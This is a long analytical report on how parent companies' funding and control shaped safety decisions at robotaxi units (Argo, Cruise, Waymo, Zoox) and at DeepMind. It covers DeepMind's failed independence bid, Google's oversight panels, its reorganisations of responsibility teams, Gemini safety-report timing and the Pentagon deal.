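Having two large owners didn't protect Argo from closure. People familiar with the matter told Fortune that Ford's decision to leave led Volkswagen to leave too. A unit that needs both of its funders is in more danger than a unit that needs only one. If each funder has an 80% chance of staying and they decide independently, the chance that both stay is 64%. A second funder makes closure less likely only if either could fund the unit alone, or if somebody else would replace the one that left, as GM did when SoftBank left Cruise.

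GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. It said expanding the service would take considerable time and money and that competition was increasing. Like Ford, it shifted its work to driver assistance for its own cars.

By then Cruise was probably more careful than it had ever been. It had given its safety chief a veto and was testing mainly with human drivers on board. This caution couldn't save it, because a small fleet with people at the wheel costs a lot and earns nothing. Managers at other units could conclude either that slowing down leads to closure or that the 2023 crash led to it, since Cruise lost its permit because of the crash. Which conclusion they draw matters for safety, and GM's stated reasons support the first more than the second.

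Closures can put pressure on units that survive. In November 2022, a few weeks after Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo, the hedge fund TCI cited their exit in a letter urging Alphabet to cut Waymo's losses sharply. Cruise's managers also knew about the closure when they began their rapid expansion in 2023, but nobody has reported that they gave it as a reason.

### Waymo's patient parent

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and became a separate company under Alphabet in 2016. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results, but the group of young businesses that includes it lost more than $4 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Alphabet can afford these losses because it made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. GM, which funded Cruise, made about $10 billion in 2023. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of its votes, so a shareholder such as TCI could complain about Waymo but couldn't force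 Alphabet to close it.

In July 2024, Alphabet promised Waymo another $5 billion over several years. That is close to the secure funding in the worked example, because Waymo's managers didn't have to win the money again at each annual budget. Outside investors have also added money, and in February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a $126 billion valuation.

Waymo has grown quickly with patient funding. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2024 and more than half a million by November 2026. Its goal was a million a week by the end of 2026, which it seemed very likely to miss. The new money reduces the fear of closure, but it also puts a different kind of pressure on Waymo, because investors who paid a price based on fast growth will expect that growth.

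#### The crash record

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. By these figures, Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

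This is the company's own analysis, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was sceptical, pointing out that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, also reported an improving record, with caveats.

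These caveats could change the size of the reduction, but they would have to be very large to eliminate it. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

#### The freeway ban and the recalls

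Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, 16 years after the project began. A year later, its cars could use freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reported that the DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard" after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reported that one car had also tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

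Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only to California. Its cars continued to use city streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* noted that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides. In November, Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reported that Waymo did not yet have a fix for one of the two problems.

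Waymo's nationwide pause is weak evidence that patient funding makes a company more willing to lose rides by making it less afraid of closure. Cruise was under far more financial pressure, and it also stopped its cars across the country within days of losing its California permits in 2023. Both companies acted after the same regulator, the DMV, had stepped in. If Waymo had started its pause before the DMV's order, that would be stronger evidence that its funding made a difference.

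The ban also shows a gap in the crash figures, because a count of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a construction zone and endangers workers but hits nobody. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a serious fault in one situation. Its growth goals may have encouraged it to start freeway service in five areas within a year, because freeways make longer trips practical. No public document shows that Waymo lowered a standard to do so. Of the four links needed to show influence, only the existence of a target is well established.

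### Why Waymo can't settle the question

Waymo had patient funding and has a good crash record, but the funding may be as much a result of Waymo's progress as a cause of it. Alphabet had an easier decision than Ford because Waymo's cars worked better. If Waymo had still needed a human to take over every few miles in 2022, TCI's letter might have been more persuasive. Units that do badly lose their funding, so nearly any unit that has had steady funding for 17 years will look successful.

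Waymo also started earlier than its competitors and had more time to learn from mistakes before it carried many passengers. It had different managers, engineers and sensors too. Any of these differences could explain part of its record, and one company's history is not enough to separate their effects from the effect of its funding.

GM spent heavily on Cruise, yet Cruise expanded quickly, which is evidence against a simple link between generous funding and caution. But GM's funding may not have been patient, because GM had also promised investors large revenues by fixed dates. As with private equity buyouts, how soon the owner wants results may matter more than how much it spends.

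A better test would compare a unit's launch standards before and after a change in its parent's finances that had nothing to do with the unit's own performance. The study of oil producers' other workplaces used this kind of change to examine injuries. There are too few robotaxi companies for this to work well, and they rarely publish their launch standards. Complete closures don't help either, since a unit that has shut down makes no later decisions to compare.

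Zoox is the closest to a second case of patient funding. Amazon has owned all of it since 2020 and waited until September 2025 for it to offer rides to the public, in Las Vegas, at first for free. Zoox had paused its driverless cars that spring and recalled the software in 270 of them after a collision in the same city. Pausing a small fleet with no paying passengers costs very little, so the pause is weak evidence of caution. Amazon doesn't publish what it spends on Zoox or what it expects in return, so outsiders can't tell how patient it has been.

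## DeepMind's failed attempt to become independent of Google

Alphabet let Waymo become a separate company and take outside investors, but DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted much more independence. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spent years seeking a structure in which no single company would control the most powerful AI they might build. They failed, although DeepMind's sought-after staff and sympathetic owner probably made it as well placed as any lab to bargain for control over safety after being sold.

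The fullest account of the talks is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. Mallaby interviewed other people too, but Hassabis took part in the talks, so the book probably leans towards his view. The offers and sums below come from Mallaby unless another source is named.

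### What DeepMind got in 2014

Hassabis didn't need to sell DeepMind, which had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources. He spent much of 2013 negotiating, and Google paid $600 million. DeepMind was to remain a separate company with access to Google's money and computing. Suleyman told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the founders also made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale.

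Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. One source said this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer questions about the agreement.

The reported terms were a large concession on paper, since Google owned every share of DeepMind, but they covered only AGI and gave the board no power over anything DeepMind built before then. Someone would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, which OpenAI and Microsoft later struggled to agree on. If Google had broken the agreement, DeepMind would have had to sue its only shareholder.

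The safety board met only once, in August 2015. Two years later, Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that its membership was still secret, and Suleyman was describing its subject as a problem 10 to 30 years away. It isn't clear whether this was the board in Hodson's contract. If it was, DeepMind's main legal protection depended on a board that had stopped meeting.

### The plan for a separate company

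The founders then sought a stronger arrangement, proposing a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Decisions would need five of the nine votes, so if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would need two of the independents to win. The choice of independents would therefore have mattered more than almost anything else in the deal. GM, by comparison, had a majority on Cruise's board by itself, with four of the seven seats.

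Suleyman called the proposed structure a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and its directors would have had to consider everyone affected by their decisions. The company could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects. The structure had more in common with OpenAI's nonprofit board than with an ordinary subsidiary.

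A board seat gives less control if the parent can cut the budget the following year. A 2018 term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, addressed this with $15 billion in funding over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice the roughly $660 million that DeepMind lost in 2019. DeepMind would have had long-term funding like Waymo's, but it would still have needed Google's computing unless it spent some of the money on another provider.

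#### The threat to leave

DeepMind's founders had a plan to leave Google. They wanted to raise $5 billion, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion.

DeepMind's expenses in 2019 were £717 million (about $990 million), according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted five years, and Hoffman's share would have lasted about one year. The new company would also have lost the work DeepMind did for other Alphabet companies, which brought in £54 million in 2017.

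Leaving would also have been difficult. The founders could resign and hope that their researchers followed, but Google would still own DeepMind. The sale contract reportedly stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, but that did not mean the founders could take it with them. They also had a financial reason to stay. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had added two years to the time they had to wait before they could leave with their full payment from the sale, which for Hassabis was probably worth around £100 million.

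The founders' bargaining power came mainly from their staff. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Google therefore had good reason to keep the founders happy, but it could do so with smaller concessions than giving up control.

### Why Google refused

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that its talks with Google about independence had ended. Parmy Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal the next month, and The Verge summarised the report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. There are three accounts of why Google refused.

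Olson's sources said Google thought a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. Google probably objected because it had paid for the research and wanted to use it. It had been pressing DeepMind for commercial work for years, and had got longer battery life on Android phones and cheaper cooling for its data centres. DeepMind's losses can't fully explain the objection, since Hodson called them a "pittance" for Alphabet and the term sheet would have committed far more.

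Suleyman gave 80,000 Hours a different reason. He said Alphabet got "cold feet" after an outside advisory council on AI collapsed within days of its launch in 2019, and feared the same would happen to the global interest company. The council's collapse may well have hurt DeepMind's case, but the talks went on for another two years. Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google that same year, 2019, so he may have known less about how the talks ended.

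The third reason came from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who argued that semi-independent status suited projects outside Google's core business, such as autonomous cars, but that AI was central to that business. This reason best fits what Alphabet did, which was to give Waymo more independence while moving DeepMind steadily closer to Google. Alphabet still kept control of Waymo, so even Waymo never got what DeepMind was asking for.

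Personal relationships may also have mattered. Hodson described Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as DeepMind's sympathiser at the top and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai replaced him.

#### Does a more valuable unit get less freedom?

Pichai's argument implies that a lab becomes less likely to win independence as its work becomes more important to its parent company. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true.

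Suppose a unit's leaders ask for independence. If the parent agrees, it keeps only part of the unit's value, because it can no longer direct the work towards its own products. If it refuses, there is a 30% chance that key staff leave and take 60% of the value with them, so the parent loses 18% of the value on average.

| | Self-driving cars | AI used in the parent's main products |
| --- | --- | --- |
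| Value the parent keeps if it agrees | 90% | 50% |
| Value it keeps on average if it refuses | 82% | 82% |
| Better choice for the parent | Agree | Refuse |

The parent would do better by agreeing to the AI unit's independence only if the chance of a walkout exceeded 83%. The founders' plan to leave could have worked only if Google had thought a mass departure was very likely.

The answer depends on how much of the unit's value depends on control. It is the same whether the unit is worth $1 billion or $100 billion, because everything is a percentage. AI research probably moved from the first column towards the second between 2014 and 2021, as Google used it in more of its products.

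The unit's total value does matter once the parent can pay people to stay. A $500 million retention package is half the value of a $1 billion unit but only 0.5% of the value of a $100 billion one. But rivals will also pay more for the staff of a valuable unit. Fortune (2026) reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic along with two other DeepMind engineers. Departures like these hurt Google, but they don't give the people who stay any more say over safety.

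The best time for DeepMind to bargain with Google was before the sale, when Hassabis could still refuse to sell. But in 2013 nobody knew what a dangerous model would look like or who would want to release it, which may be why the founders settled for a promise about AGI.

#### What DeepMind got instead

Olson reported that after the talks failed, a board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. The board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Under the founders' plan, Alphabet would have had a third of the board seats.

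DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". It kept its separate status for two more years. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain. Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the merger would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems "safely and responsibly". A few months later, Suleyman said that "in a way DeepMind was never independent".

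### The DeepMind Health review panel

While the founders were negotiating in private, DeepMind tried public oversight in one part of its business, DeepMind Health, which it set up in February 2016 to work with British hospitals. Its main product, Streams, was a phone app that warned doctors and nurses of sudden kidney damage. Streams displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service algorithm and didn't use AI at the time. The main worry was that Google might get hold of patients' records.

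DeepMind announced a panel of nine unpaid-for-silence outsiders alongside the division.

Members of DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel did not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense. Their only duty was to publish an annual report, according to the second of these reports (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). For the first report, the panel chose an expert and commissioned a legal opinion on how DeepMind used data.

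That first report, in July 2017, found no sign that DeepMind was sharing patient data with Google. It warned that the public would find this hard to believe, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). The same year, Britain's privacy regulator found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in how it passed patient records to DeepMind.

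By June 2018 the panel was more worried about Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reported that it had asked DeepMind Health to be open about its business model and its ability to stick to it "without being overridden by Alphabet". The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought DeepMind was doing "an excellent job overall", but he wanted Suleyman's assurances about independence put into a binding public form so that they would still hold if Suleyman left.

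DeepMind welcomed the report, and King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind Health into its new health division. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. The panel ended because the unit it was set up to review no longer existed in that form.

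Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". To Hodson, the takeover seemed to break this promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google couldn't use the data for its other products. DeepMind may have kept its word about the data, but it could not keep the division independent, which had been Huppert's worry. Suleyman left DeepMind the following year.

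Panel member Mike Bracken had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert responded that the panel's freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

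Outsiders tended to agree with Huppert about the panel's independence. Nicola Perrin, who ran Understanding Patient Data, told the Science Media Centre that the panel had "not been afraid to ask critical questions". The panel could put pressure on DeepMind by criticizing it publicly, because DeepMind needed hospitals to trust it. But the panel had no vote on the takeover, and Bracken's complaint looks stronger after November 2018 than when he resigned.

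### Google's 2019 advisory council

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included a philosopher, a former American diplomat and several computer scientists. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions, according to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019).

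Suleyman, who had spent two years helping to set up the council, admitted that it would have had no legal power to block a technology. Google would also have decided what the council saw.

Google's AI ethics council lasted about a week. According to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*, nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people. IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying this wasn't "the right forum" for him. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it couldn't work "in the current environment".

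Suleyman later recalled that the council had nine members and lost half of them, but Google listed eight members, and Time counted only one departure that week. Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, regretted that it ended. She wrote that its members knew things Google didn't and would have said exactly what they thought (Bryson, 2019).

Commercial targets had no obvious role in this failure. Google's own staff brought down the council in a dispute over its membership. The episode is weak evidence against the board DeepMind wanted, because that board would have had real votes and a legal charter. But it suggests that the three independent seats would have been hard to fill, since people chosen to represent the wider public will hold some views that a lab's employees find offensive. If the board lost its independent members over this, it would be split evenly between DeepMind and Alphabet.

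### Hassabis's case for influence from within

Hassabis later came to think he could do more for safety through his influence inside Google than through a governance board. The history of these boards gives him some support, since one met once, another never met, and the health panel couldn't save the unit it was reviewing. An executive who works on a model every day sees problems months before an outside director does, and can move engineers to fix them without waiting for a vote. Google also supplied DeepMind's resources, and Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that people can make progress on safety only if they have the latest systems and the resources to work on them.

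But the founders originally argued that no single company should control such a powerful technology, however well its managers behaved. Google can overrule Hassabis, so his influence doesn't resolve that concern.

Influence also depends on holding the right job. An engineer told Fortune that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, though Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and his successor reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis said he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". He may still have a lot of influence, but only as long as Google's executives want to listen. Huppert had raised the same problem about Suleyman's assurances eight years earlier.

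Hassabis also has an obvious reason to prefer influence, because Google had refused him independence. A good test of his view would be a release that he delayed or changed on safety grounds against Google's commercial wishes, but the public accounts of the talks include no such case. They also don't identify a release that the nine-member board would have stopped, so nobody can say which arrangement would have made DeepMind's models safer.

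Hassabis still supports some outside control. In July 2026 he called for an American-led watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Google couldn't dissolve such a body in a reorganisation. The watchdog would also apply to Google's competitors, so a lab that had to wait for approval would fall less far behind than one restrained only by its own board.

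## Who controls safety staff and releases inside Google, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders failed to get a separate board for the lab, so its safety decisions now go through Google's ordinary chain of command. Most people who test AI models for large companies also have no board seat and no contract protecting their findings, and their influence depends largely on whom they report to.

The reporting line affects how early reviewers see a model. Reviewers who sit near the developers usually see models sooner, and they hear about design choices that a formal test might miss. Suppose a serious fault takes six weeks to fix. The developers can fix it on schedule if reviewers first see the model ten weeks before launch, but if reviewers see it only two weeks before, the fix requires a four-week delay, and somebody has to argue for it with an executive who has promised a date.

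Who controls safety staff also affects what happens after a finding. Some reviewers can only advise, while others can block a release by withholding approval. The head of the reviewers' department normally sets their budget and decides promotions. A reviewer who has already delayed two launches may hesitate to delay a third if the head of launches writes their annual appraisal.

Being close to the developers can therefore help reviewers find faults but discourage them from insisting on a fix. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the company fixes every fault the reviewers insist on.

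| Where the reviewers work | Serious faults they find in time | Share they insist on fixing | Faults fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under the head of model development | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| In a separate department, with limited access to models | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| In a department that also protects the company's reputation, with limited access | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| In a separate department, with full access | 80% | 90% | 72% |

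Moving reviewers away from the developers barely helps in this example if the reviewers also lose access. It makes things worse if their new managers have their own reasons to avoid bad news.

### Google's responsibility teams before 2026

In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team, then its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said this would make governance more centralised. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a January 2024 WIRED story, reported that some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users. By the time it was published, the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. Google said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but wouldn't give details, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title.

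DeepMind was moving closer to Google's products in the same period. In 2023 Alphabet stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the group for businesses with less immediate impact, and began counting it among its corporate costs, Fortune (2023) reported. After DeepMind merged with Google Brain, the combined lab built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Two people described growing fatigue from the pressure to turn research into products, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

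In April 2024 Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google's research division into DeepMind. He wrote in a staff memo that he wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*). Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group. Pichai also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more "red team" testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

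The April 2024 move probably gave these researchers better access to Gemini, but it also put them inside the organisation that had to deliver it. Google said the changes as a whole were meant "to improve velocity and execution". Pichai saw no conflict between safety and speed, and there may not have been one, since a fault found early causes less delay.

Google's published documents describe some separation between developers and reviewers. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialised teams ran the final safety tests on the image generator independently of its developers, and DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the model before launch. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) also describes expert reviews before launches. It isn't publicly clear whose decision would stand if reviewers wanted to hold back a major Gemini model and the executive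 in charge wanted to release it.

### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams for developers and for the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He would therefore have to delay an unsafe model while also being responsible for the app that depends on it.

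The practical change may be smaller than the change in titles. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. Hassabis, who remains an adviser on models and research, wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three DeepMind engineers saw the reshuffle as a loss of independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Axios reported that Kavukcuoglu told staff the mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed, but that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity."

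#### The team that moved to global affairs

Later that month Google told staff that about 90 people on DeepMind's responsibility team would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect users' mental state.

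Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported concern that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

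Google gave almost the opposite reason in 2024, when it said responsibility staff should work where the models are built. Google could have meant both. A central team can apply the same standard to search, the Gemini app and cloud services, while a team inside DeepMind sees each model sooner. But Google hasn't explained why closeness to the developers matters less now than in 2024.

The move could make the team more independent in one respect. Its managers no longer answer to Kavukcuoglu, and the multitask model predicts more safety work from people who gain less from a launch. Global affairs also has to deal with regulators after something goes wrong, which is a good reason to want thorough tests. But the division is also arguing against strict regulation, so a written finding that a model could help somebody build a weapon is awkward for it. It might prefer fewer tests or softer wording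 in the results, even though it has no launch date to meet.

Combining safety and policy wasn't entirely new at DeepMind either. Tom Lue, a vice president, oversees its legal, public policy and frontier safety governance teams, according to an undated Stanford profile, *Tom Lue*. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* says the moved team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing and that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay at DeepMind. If that's right, the moved team can still run its tests. But the article cites no source, and access to computing doesn't guarantee early access to an unfinished model.

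Google's rule for stopping a launch depends on these tests. In July Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that Google "would not be launching" a model without suitable safeguards if it had reached a critical capability level. She said no model had reached that level, citing Google's own evaluations. An executive could weaken the rule without breaking it by giving the testers less time or a smaller budget, which would make them less likely to find that a model had reached the critical level.

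Google planned the transfer for early September. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a safety document for a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October, so the reorganisation did not stop Google from publishing these documents. Publication doesn't settle the staff's concerns about what the team can see and how freely it can object before a release. Nobody has publicly identified a test that the team dropped after the move or a warning that Google overruled.

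### Gemini's release dates and safety reports

Google has released at least one major Gemini model before publishing its safety report. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later, it had still not published a model card, which describes a model's limits and safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

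Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. It said in the card that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 models were generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Google had released the model in limited form. It called the March model a "Preview" in the first card, but renamed it "Experimental" in a later version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*.

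Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, told Fortune that the late model card and its missing test results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might have finished the tests and decided not to publish the results until everybody could use the model. The dates show that Google published the card after releasing the model, but not whether it had finished testing before the release. No public document connects this order to a commercial target.

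Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November 2025, the month Gemini briefly overtook its rivals. The card gave more information than earlier ones, and Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explained how Google had looked for ways the model might help someone cause severe harm. Google was under heavy competitive pressure that year too, so pressure doesn't always delay reports.

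#### The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and then another in mid-July. Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August. Google had still not released the model on 3 September, although it had released four smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

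The reported reasons for Google's three missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro are mostly about performance rather than safety. Three engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding. Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*. Company sources told Axios that low morale was partly to blame.

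One account of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro mentions safety. Google was discussing the model's abilities and the industry's safety standards with the American government, according to 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Google called the talks productive. The summary attributes the delay to the model's weak coding and the number of groups inside Google with an interest in each release, not to the talks.

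The delay shows that Google will miss a public date, and accept a fall in its share price, when it thinks a model isn't good enough. It is less clear whether Google would also delay a model that was excellent at coding but had an unresolved safety problem. By then, each extra week would do more commercial damage, because customers would have waited longer and competitors would be further ahead.

Alphabet's leaders were also pushing for speed. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) cites a person who said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged DeepMind to move faster at a meeting of hundreds of employees in April. In August Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for quite a long time.

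The Flash releases probably put more strain on safety reviewers than the missing flagship did. The four models came out between May and 2 September, one every five weeks on average, and the last two were only three weeks apart. Closely related models may need less testing than a new flagship, since reviewers can reuse earlier results. But faster releases leave a team less time for each model unless Google gives it more staff or better automated tests.

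### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reported that over 580 employees, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Developers can see very little of how a customer uses a model on a classified network, so the contract is one of the few places where they can set limits.

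DeepMind had once been promised something quite different.

The 2014 sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to a statement by Hassabis quoted in Alex Turner's essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner worked on safety research at DeepMind until June 2026. Google's 2018 AI principles also ruled out AI for weapons designed to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google dropped both limits in February 2025, in an announcement Hassabis co-wrote. He said afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles".

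DeepMind employees had already circulated a letter in 2024 protesting Google's military contracts. Three months later, one of them told TIME that they had received "no meaningful response from leadership".

In 2026 Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon. By his account, he sent it to Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who didn't rule on it but passed it to Google's senior policy staff, whose division now also manages the responsibility team. Fairly junior employees reviewed it first, and he says the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

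Turner also wanted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign over the deal, and had lunch with him. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his longer account, Turner recalls that when he first raised Google's government contracts in February, Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, the business that sells to government customers. Dean had publicly opposed AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, but doesn't know.

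Turner argues that the agreement disproves Hassabis's view that having a say in decisions does more for safety than formal rules. He doubts that influence could win binding limits elsewhere if it won none here. The agreement is probably the closest thing to a public test of Hassabis's view, and the result counts against it. It isn't conclusive, because Turner wasn't in the negotiations and accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Turner is also a critic who resigned over the deal. He describes his own proposal first-hand, but his judgement of the contract relies on reports about its terms.

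#### Whether Google's ownership explains the deal

OpenAI, which has no parent company, signed a similar agreement, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI said its contract protected limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though Turner cites analysts who found wide loopholes. After Anthropic refused to drop its own limits, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

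Companies with and without parent companies signed, so ownership can't be the main reason. Anthropic refused even though it depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing. Pressure from a powerful customer seems a better explanation. There is also no evidence that a revenue target at Alphabet drove Google's decision, although every other company could see from Anthropic's treatment what might happen if it refused.

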